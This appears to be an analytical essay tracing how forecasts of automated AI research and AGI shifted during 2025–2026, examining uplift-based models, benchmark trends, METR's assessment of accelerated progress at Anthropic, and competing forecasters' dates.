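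The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that Lifland moved his median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, from 2031 to 2033. He attributes the change to corrections to the model and to "downlift", the group's word for METR's result, but does not say how much of the two-year shift came from each.

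Kokotajlo moved his own AGI median from 2028 to the end of 2029 in August, after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt had just cut the estimated chance of full automation of AI research from 25% to 15% by the start of 2029, and from 50% to 45% by the start of 2033. Greenblatt's post explained the cuts without mentioning the trial. Benchmarks had improved steadily in 2025, when Greenblatt had thought a jump to eight-hour time horizons quite possible. Reaching one-month tasks at 80% success by the start of 2028 would have required time horizons to double every 96 days. Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 170 days and put the chance of reaching that milestone on time at roughly 25%.

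So of the three forecasters who moved later that summer, only Lifland named field evidence as a cause.

### The AI Futures Model of December 2025

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the two older models at the end of 2025. It extends METR's time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder needs. It then simulates how quickly a leading company reaches that amount, given its computing power, its staff and help from its own AI.

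With Lifland's median parameters, the new model gave December 2031 for a superhuman coder. The older time-horizon model had given January 2027 if horizons grow faster than exponentially and September 2028 if they grow exponentially, so the new date was 5 or 3.25 years later. The group broke down the five-year difference:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller research speed-ups before full coding automation | About 2 years |
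| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Counting computing power for experiments as an input to research | About 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | About 1 year |

The largest item agrees with METR's finding that AI helped less than people thought, but it didn't result from that finding. Part of the two years came from the treatment of diminishing returns. The rest came from giving pre-automation AI a smaller uplift, and the interpolation bug accounts for half of that reduction. The post cites METR's trial only in a footnote, as a warning that people overestimate their own uplift. It attributes the change in views more to better modelling than to new evidence.

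Newspapers then overstated the change. Several compared 2027, which had been the group's most likely year, with the new median dates. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes well before the median. In Lifland's corrected time-horizon model of May 2025, for example, the most likely year for a superhuman coder was 2027 and the median was February 2029. The January 2026 clarification gives the medians that the articles should have compared.

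| Forecast | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |

The often-quoted "three to five years" describes a model's output. The forecasters who built that model had never fully believed the earlier one. In April 2025, Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was already 2030, because he allowed for mistakes nobody had yet found.

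In the December post, Kokotajlo also wrote that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate than time horizons, "if only we had the data". He found time horizons hard to interpret and didn't know whether an Automated Coder needed a horizon of one month or a hundred years. The data he had in mind would come from a high-quality uplift study every six months over several years, and METR had published one such study.

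### Kwa's simpler model

Thomas Kwa built a model around uplift anyway. Kwa's February 2026 note for METR objects that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and is far too sensitive to one of them, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Changing that parameter alone could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's model has eight parameters and no time horizon:

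$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}, \qquad f = \sigma\big(v\,(\log CS - \log E)\big).$$

Here $S$ is the efficiency of AI software, $L$ the number of human researchers, $C$ computing power and $f$ the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The first equation gives the growth of software efficiency. Automation multiplies the effective workforce by $1/(1-f)$. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set the returns to labour and computing power, and $\beta$ sets how much harder new improvements become as the easy ones run out. In the second equation, $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function METR uses for time horizons, $E$ is the effective compute at which AI automates half of all tasks, and $v$ sets how quickly automation spreads as effective compute grows.

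Kwa made three assumptions that push dates later: horizons never grow faster than exponentially, AI never automates everything, and no task can substitute for another. The median simulation still reaches 99% automation in 2032. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

The second equation can be rearranged to show what drives that date. Since uplift in this model is $U = 1/(1-f)$,

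$$U - 1 = \frac{f}{1-f} = \left(\frac{CS}{E}\right)^{v}.$$

If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kwa assumes software efficiency initially improves fivefold a year and computing power grows 2.6-fold, a combined factor of 13. The table starts in January 2026 and uses that growth rate throughout. The three values of $1/v$ are the bottom, midpoint and top of Kwa's range.

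| $1/v$ | Doubling time of uplift minus one | 99% automation, starting from a share of 37.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.9 months | Around the end of 2028 |
| 2.85 | 9.2 months | Autumn 2031 |
| 4.2 | 13.6 months | Spring 2034 |

Varying $v$ across its range moves the forecast by more than five years. Varying the share already automated across Kwa's range, 25% to 50%, moves it by only about 15 months when $v$ is at its middle value. In Kwa's own sensitivity analysis, too, $v$ and $\beta$ matter most and the other parameters have modest effects. Even a perfect measurement of present uplift would therefore narrow the forecast only a little. A forecaster needs at least two measurements, some time apart, to estimate how fast uplift is rising.

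In a reply to Kwa, Lifland doubted that measuring uplift would narrow the range of dates much. The two agreed that uplift could plausibly be the better input by the end of 2026. Kwa thought rough guesses of uplift were already evidence against the latest dates. If uplift was 1.6 at the start of 2026, and AI had automated at most 20% of research a year earlier (an uplift of 1.25), automation was rising too fast for a date like 2049.

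The trouble is that the slope depends on the difference between two small numbers, neither of which anyone had measured well.

| Uplift in January 2025 | Doubling time implied by an uplift of 1.6 in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1.11 | 4.9 months |
| 1.25 | 9.5 months |
| 1.43 | 25 months |

The 1.6 came from the AI Futures Model's website, and Lifland corrected it to 1.8 during the exchange. That correction alone shortens the doubling time in the middle row to 7.2 months. The 0.84 that METR measured for early 2025 can't go in the table, because an exponential can't grow from a negative number. The evidence from February 2026 favors Lifland's side of the argument.

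### Earlier dates in spring 2026

The next revision moved the forecasts earlier instead, again mainly because of benchmarks. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had released a new version of its task suite, on which horizons grew faster, and new models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5.

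The group used real-world evidence as secondary support, citing Claude Code, which had passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. The group does not list METR's repeat trial, which had come out in February, among its reasons. Leaving it out was defensible because METR had called the trial's data unreliable.

Greenblatt also reversed course in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), raising the estimated chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Greenblatt had watched AI agents complete software projects that would take a person months, provided the agents could easily check their own work. The post also estimates that horizons on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies are shorter than on METR's suite by a factor of only two or three, and that this factor isn't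 growing quickly. With a four-month doubling time, that gap would delay a forecast by four to six months. Naam's later estimate of a factor of 33 for OpenAI implies a delay of 20 months, and the two also disagree about how fast the gap is growing.

### The uplift model of August 2026

By August the group was ready to try the method Kokotajlo had wished for. The simple version in Lifland and colleagues' update has three inputs: present coding uplift $U_0$, the doubling time $D$ of uplift minus one, and the uplift $U^*$ that corresponds to an Automated Coder. The wait is

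$$D \cdot \log_2\left(\frac{U^* - 1}{U_0 - 1}\right).$$

The calculation subtracts one from the uplift because an uplift of 1 means no help. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026 gives May 2028.

The table changes one input at a time.

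| Input changed | Doublings needed | Automated Coder | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | May 2028 | |
| Present uplift 1.04 (new developers in METR's repeat trial) | 8.89 | Spring 2030 | 23 months later |
| Present uplift 1.7 (Greenblatt, for AI research labour as a whole) | 4.76 | August 2028 | 3 months later |
| Present uplift 4 (survey of Anthropic's staff) | 2.66 | September 2027 | 8 months earlier |
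| Doubling time 10 months | 4.25 | Early 2030 | 21 months later |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.25 | November 2027 | 6 months earlier |
| Threshold 32 (the full model's median) | 4.95 | September 2028 | 4 months later |

The effect of AI, measured as uplift minus one, is 0.04 in the trial and 3 in the survey, a 75-fold difference. Choosing one over the other moves the forecast date by only 31 months, because a 75-fold difference is 6.2 doublings. Getting the doubling time wrong by a factor of two moves the date by 21 months. People have argued for more than a year about how much AI helps programmers. How fast that help is growing matters nearly as much to the forecast but has been discussed less.

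Even the spring 2030 date is probably too late for what METR measured. The 1.04 figure comes from trial data collected in late 2025, not August 2026. Counting the same 44 months from November 2025 moves the date up to the summer of 2029. METR also thinks selection effects made its figure too low.

Kokotajlo sets present uplift at 2 as a compromise. He treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, then gives weight to the survey and to Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7. A value of 2 is also consistent with METR's July note, in which Kwa inferred an uplift above 2 from Anthropic's code output.

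The five-month doubling time has weaker support. It starts from the two surveys at Anthropic, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore doubled 3.6 times, or about once every two months. The newer survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model well ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend on Epoch's capabilities index. The group therefore replaced that survey's date with the later date at which a model on the trend would have been as capable, which lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then raised it to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

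The two surveys also sampled differently. The 1.25 figure is a median among people chosen from the 30 heaviest Claude Code users, while the 4 is a geometric mean from a later poll.

The AI Futures Project concedes that Anthropic's staff probably exaggerate, but argues that this does not distort the growth rate unless the exaggeration has been increasing. That is true only if people exaggerate uplift minus one by a constant factor. If they instead always overstate uplift itself by 20%, the true figures would be 1.04 and 3.33, and uplift minus one would have grown 56-fold rather than twelvefold. A constant error of this kind would make the reported growth too slow, whereas a growing exaggeration would make it too fast, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

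Greenblatt's estimates offer a partial check on Kokotajlo's figure. Briefly's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), which quotes Greenblatt's post of the same title, gives an engineering speed-up of about 1.4 at AI companies at the start of 2026 and 1.6 at OpenAI and Anthropic by April. The speed-up minus one therefore rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in three months, which implies a doubling time of 5.1 months. This is close to Kokotajlo's figure, but the confirmation is weak because rounding alone would allow anything from 3.4 to 10.4 months and Kokotajlo was already deferring to Greenblatt's view.

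A reader commenting on the post raised the more basic objection that a speed-up measured while people and AI work together doesn't show that the AI could work alone, as an Automated Coder must. If AI couldn't do some essential part of the job, a company could see a very high uplift and still need its engineers. The full version of the model rules this out by assumption. Its curve for the share of coding tasks automated levels off above 100%, so at some level of capability AI can do every task. The group considers it unrealistic that people would remain better at some important coding tasks forever. They may be right that AI will eventually do every task, but the last few could still take much longer to automate than the trend implies, and an uplift of 2 provides almost no information about them.

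The full model also differs in using uplift to set the effective compute an Automated Coder needs, rather than to extrapolate directly over time. The doubling time shortens as automation nears completion, and the pace also varies with changes in computing power, staff and AI's own contribution to research.

### Three anchors with similar dates

The August update ran the full model with three anchors, which are measures used to set the capability an Automated Coder needs. The anchors were time horizon, uplift and revenue. For revenue, the group fitted an exponential curve relating the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to capability on Epoch's index, then guessed how much revenue that developer would have when it had just built an Automated Coder.

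Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The group expects growth to slow and uses a current rate of fivefold to sevenfold a year. At that rate, two forecasters who disagree tenfold about the revenue required will disagree by 14 to 17 months about the date. Revenue also depends on factors other than capability, such as profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for customers. Revenue has the advantage as a measure that customers pay for what AI does for them, and no evaluator has to design a task.

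All three anchors gave similar dates. Kokotajlo had guessed the parameters without calculating the results in his head, so he was struck by the agreement and became somewhat more confident.

The three anchors are not fully independent. Each sets only the capability required. The group then uses the same model, with the same projections of computing power, staff and software progress, to estimate when AI will reach it, so an error in those projections would shift all three dates together. The same few people also chose the thresholds. No company has had an Automated Coder, so nobody can observe the time horizon, uplift or revenue that goes with one. A forecaster who feels that the milestone is about two years away may choose three thresholds that are each about two years away. The group acknowledges this risk of unconscious bias. Its members tried not to look at results while choosing parameters,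 although Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift inputs.

Revenue doesn't depend on METR's task suite, so the similar dates make it less likely that a peculiarity of the suite has been driving the forecasts. They are much weaker evidence about whether the thresholds are right.

The group gives uplift more weight than time horizon or revenue. It thinks the uplift of an Automated Coder is easier to guess than the horizon or revenue, and it expects uplift's growth to be closer to exponential. It admits that time horizon is easier to measure than uplift.

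### Grading AI 2027 against events

A fourth method, which needs no threshold, is to stretch a scenario's dates if events are following it more slowly than predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%, and the August update gives a range of 70% to 90%.

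The individual measures varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the scenario's 85%. The 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the original model at the scenario's speed, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

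Research uplift was among the measures that fell behind, and the field trial had its clearest effect on this measure. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said it had overestimated uplift in early 2025 because METR's trial hadn't come out when it wrote *AI 2027*. It estimated that uplift in late 2025 was about what it had originally thought it was at the start of that year, so uplift had grown during 2025, but from a lower base. The project suggested that the scenario's grade was arguably unfairly harsh as a result. However, a lower starting level still delays the dates in a forecast.

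In the scenario, coding is fully automated at the beginning of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. If progress runs at a fraction $p$ of the scenario's speed, full automation comes $1.75/p$ years after publication.

| Speed relative to the scenario | Full coding automation |
|---|---|
| 90% | March 2027 |
| 75% | Mid-2027 |
| 65% | December 2027 |
| 60% | Early 2028 |

This calculation assumes that the fraction stays constant, which is doubtful. Most of the dramatic change in *AI 2027* comes from research speed-ups in 2027, and grading its predictions for 2025 and 2026 can't test a fivefold research speed-up that nobody has reached. In February Lifland and Kokotajlo also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the start of the rapid phase from late 2027 to mid-2028. The result also depends on which measures are included. The largest miss in August was public awareness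 of AI, which doesn't directly affect how fast AI improves.

### The authors' own forecasts

Each member of the group adjusts the model's output to reach a personal forecast. In August these were the dates for an Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
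| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three assume that AI companies move as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. The group had been unclear about this assumption before August, so comparisons with its earlier medians are slightly imprecise.

Kokotajlo mostly accepts the model and moves its date one month earlier because of the grading exercise. Lifland moves his later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and possible shortages of training data. Halstead thinks the model is overconfident and cuts its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. One of Halstead's worries is that AI's judgement and trustworthiness will improve more slowly than its technical skill, so uplift would stop following its trend once they became the limiting factor.

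Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and have the same trials and surveys available, but their median forecasts are 26 months apart. This gap is almost as large as the 31-month difference between starting the model from METR's 1.04 and from the 4 that Anthropic's staff reported. Using METR's lower figure without adjustment, along with Kokotajlo's other inputs, gives a date near the 90th percentile of his forecast but only a few months after Lifland's median.

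## Measured acceleration of research inside AI companies

The August models could only estimate how much AI was speeding up research from its effects on individual engineers. In November 2026, METR published an estimate that the overall pace of progress at one company, Anthropic, was about twice the earlier rate. This estimate supported earlier forecast dates, whereas field trials and productivity statistics had mostly supported later ones. National productivity figures still showed little effect of AI.

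### Why research could speed up before the economy does

Automating AI research produces better AI, which can automate more research. Forethought, a research organisation, examines whether this feedback could cause a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI progress keeps accelerating even with fixed computing power. Fixed computing power limits how many experiments AI can run at once, and training each new generation could take months. Forethought finds that both obstacles would slow progress, but that researchers could plausibly work around them, because better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient.

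The time needed for further progress depends heavily on the strength of the feedback. Suppose progress now runs at twice its old pace, so a year's worth of old progress takes six months. If each year's worth raises the pace by another 50%, four years' worth takes 14 months. If each raises the pace by only 10%, four years' worth takes 21 months, and with no feedback it takes 24.

An AI company builds the tools, employs the researchers who use them and controls the computing power, so it can use AI in its research without waiting for customers to reorganise or regulators to change a rule. Forecasters who expect AI to strongly accelerate its own development therefore treat its effect on AI research as the most important real-world measure, and weak effects in hospitals or banks do little to change their minds.

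The economy still affects the feedback, because revenue pays for computing power. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the combined revenue growth of the leading AI companies, excluding Gemini, as 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in 2026 up to the time of writing. Much of that acceleration could happen without any company growing faster, as Anthropic's share of the total increases. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At those rates, the total grows about fourfold a year if Anthropic has a tenth of it and nearly sevenfold if Anthropic has half.

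### What METR examined at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its AI, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

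METR's evidence included data on each stage of training, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI was speeding up work, and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). METR also examined staffing data and employee surveys, but it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

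AP (2026) summarized the result as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's conclusion is narrower, because it concerns well-specified tasks and compares the present pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared that conclusion.

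The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
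| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR gives two possible reasons for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's early scores may be too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the others a poor comparison.

Adding the newest internal models, which outsiders can't test, raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend.

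Unlike a field trial, METR's assessment measured the finished output of the research, namely better models, so METR did not have to estimate how many hours anyone saved. Useless code or a backlog of unreviewed changes can't inflate the result. But METR measured that output largely with benchmarks, so the assessment can't show whether benchmarks predict performance on less well-specified work. If performance on such work has kept improving at its old rate, a forecaster who halves the wait for a milestone because of METR's finding will be too early by half the original wait.

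### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80% of it. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

Code output has a similar history. Anthropic dates the first increase to 2025, when Claude started running code itself, and the steeper one to 2026, when models worked alone for longer. This timing makes a growing contribution from AI plausible but doesn't establish the 80% figure.

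A forecaster needs the part of the pace that is due to AI. If the total pace is $P$ and AI accounts for a share $a$ of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, AI's part is $P^a$. METR's central figures, $P = 2$ and $a = 0.8$, give $2^{0.8}$, or 1.74, close to the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project uses.

| Total pace | AI's part if its share is 50% | AI's part if its share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.14 | 1.23 |
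| 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 2.41 |

Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If 1.4 is the right total, AI's part falls almost entirely within that range, and there is little reason to revise a forecast like Greenblatt's. The case for a large revision therefore depends on whether Anthropic's data should outweigh the wider set of models, and on evidence that METR could not publish.

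### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other AI developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists the main omissions as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the private case is stronger than the public one, which is a fair inference about METR's confidence. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers are uncertain how to combine them. The 80% is best treated as the judgement of well-informed people, because readers have no calculation to check.

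METR was at least willing to contradict Anthropic, whose public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

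### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra explains that, to meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI rather than from computing power or other inputs.

In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it might imminently meet this threshold. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted assessment, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold, but it based this on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The amended filing is therefore only weak confirmation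 of what METR measured.

Cotra also argues that the acceleration could compound. If researchers who now do a year's work in about a month build better AI, they will soon be faster still, and a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. This argument depends on the size of the present uplift. Cotra's estimate that Anthropic needs an uplift of about 10 is close to the 12 that its staff reported in October, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that the 12 comes from informal Slack polls answered with emoji. METR treats those polls as very loose evidence.

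### Figures from OpenAI

OpenAI reports that its agents passed 79% of checks on training runs, a much higher rate than on research tasks or complex coding. So AI can already do a lot of the supervision in AI research, but much less of the engineering that the research depends on.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep using the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli converts these answers into an uplift of about 1.3. The same figure follows from two assumptions used earlier, that speed grows with the square root of staff and that labour and computing power have weights of 0.55 and 0.45:

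$$\left(\frac{1}{1-0.4}\right)^{1/2} \approx 1.29, \qquad \left(\frac{1}{1-0.3}\right)^{0.45/0.55} \approx 1.34.$$

By the same reasoning, if AI made a company's researchers seven times as fast, the company would rather lose 98% of those researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than lose the AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to either trade.

But the researchers measured the 1.3 uplift relative to GPT-5.2, which was already useful, rather than to having no AI. If GPT-5.2 gave an uplift of 1.4, Greenblatt's estimate for engineering at AI companies at the start of 2026, the total uplift is between 1.8 and 1.9. Greenblatt's formula then gives an overall pace of between 1.25 and 1.3, compared with about 1.1 if the total uplift is 1.3. Even the higher pace is far below the 1.7 inferred for Anthropic.

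The two companies could differ that much, but their researchers were also asked different questions. Tadepalli suspects that asking for a multiple invites large answers, since few people who claim to be 12 times as productive would say they were 1,100% more productive. Asking about giving up colleagues introduces a different bias, because researchers may be reluctant to trade away people they work with.

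### The AI Futures Project moves its dates to 2027

In August, Daniel Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, with a median of the end of 2028 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that all of them now expected it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their largest single reason was METR's assessment. On their reading, AI's speedup of progress was five months ahead of the schedule in the scenario *AI 2027*. When the group had graded that scenario earlier, events were running behind its schedule.

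They used several methods, which rest on different inputs.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The recent pace of AI progress |
| Extend reported worker uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 | Self-reports |
| Extend the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | A graph published by Anthropic |
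| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on Epoch's index | December 2027 | Self-reports |
| The same, assuming no meaningful automation a year earlier | July 2027 | That assumption in place of self-reports |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Sometime in 2027 | The assumption that software progress feeds on itself |
| The August model, keeping only runs that match METR's figures | February 2027 | METR's estimate of the pace due to AI |

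Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run. The first method gives a date in 2027 even without further acceleration, because the recent pace is already much faster than the old one.

Among the methods that give a date with a specified month or season, the two that use self-reports give the latest dates. Dropping them would therefore move the group's dates earlier, even though people usually suspect self-reports of exaggerating AI's effect. The group thinks reported uplift may be too high, which would make the date later, but also that uplift may grow faster than exponentially, which would make it earlier.

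The agreement among the seven dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the methods use Anthropic data from roughly the same year. Several also depend on METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's pace rose. If that estimate were too high, those dates would all be later.

The last method, which keeps only the runs that reached 1.7, treats the estimate as certain and assumes that the rest of the model is sound. In August, the group's most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be raising the pace of research 1.7-fold by November. To move a forecaster from 4% to even odds, METR's findings would have to be 24 times as likely if the true figure were at least 1.7 as if it were lower. The public evidence is hardly that strong, given a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 for the total pace.

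It may be better to conclude from such a surprise that the model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues considered several ways it might be wrong but reached no firm conclusion. In the median run that passes the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. This is somewhat at odds with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life".

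The group also tried keeping only the runs in which AI multiplied the pace of research by 1.2 in May and by 1.7 in November. This moved the dates later. In these runs the gain over the unassisted pace rose from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling every 3.3 months. In the runs selected on November alone, it usually grew even faster.

### Other explanations and possible bottlenecks

METR did not rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that, in Greenblatt's formula, twice the usual amount would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Even if AI prompted such an increase by making researchers faster, the increase would still matter for forecasts, because a company can't keep raising the share of its chips that it devotes to experiments.

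If AI's help with research were decisive, the companies with the best internal models should pull further ahead. Tadepalli argues that Google DeepMind's newest Gemini models have instead closed much of the gap in publicly released models in six months, although Google's results on automated research look more like OpenAI's than like what METR describes at Anthropic. This is only modest evidence against a decisive effect, because Google may have caught up through computing power or ideas that other companies already had, and it may still be behind on unreleased models.

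Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. METR also warns that AI companies may be running out of informative benchmarks, because models now score near the maximum on many of Anthropic's.

### Which milestone each date refers to

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the new forecasts have moved in the right direction but gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat less than even odds. Ege Erdil still expects a much longer wait, and put the median for full automation at 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute, which polls specialists and people with strong forecasting records, published even later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters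 Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
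| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median of 2047 |

The forecasts differ partly because they are for different milestones. Full automation is much broader than a Superhuman AI Researcher, so Erdil's date of 2040 doesn't directly contradict a date of 2027 for automated research. His 20% is more comparable to the AI Futures Project's 35% to 65%, and there the two disagree even after allowing an extra year.

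The institute's dates are harder to reconcile with the group's. Matching a 90th-percentile professional is a lower standard than beating the top experts, yet the panels expect it two decades later. Their members answered in April and May, before METR's assessment, so their forecasts don't show how they would respond to the November evidence. The medians are also conditional on AI reaching the milestone this century.

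Tadepalli thinks the main dispute is over the step from automated AI research to AI that outperforms experts in every field. Many people who forecast late dates expect that step to require data from other fields, which faster AI research might not supply. METR's assessment provides no evidence about this step, but results on test suites of paid work do. The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of visual and audio work, and scores on it rose steeply in 2026. Even after allowing for changed test conditions, that rise is evidence that recent progress has not been confined to AI research.
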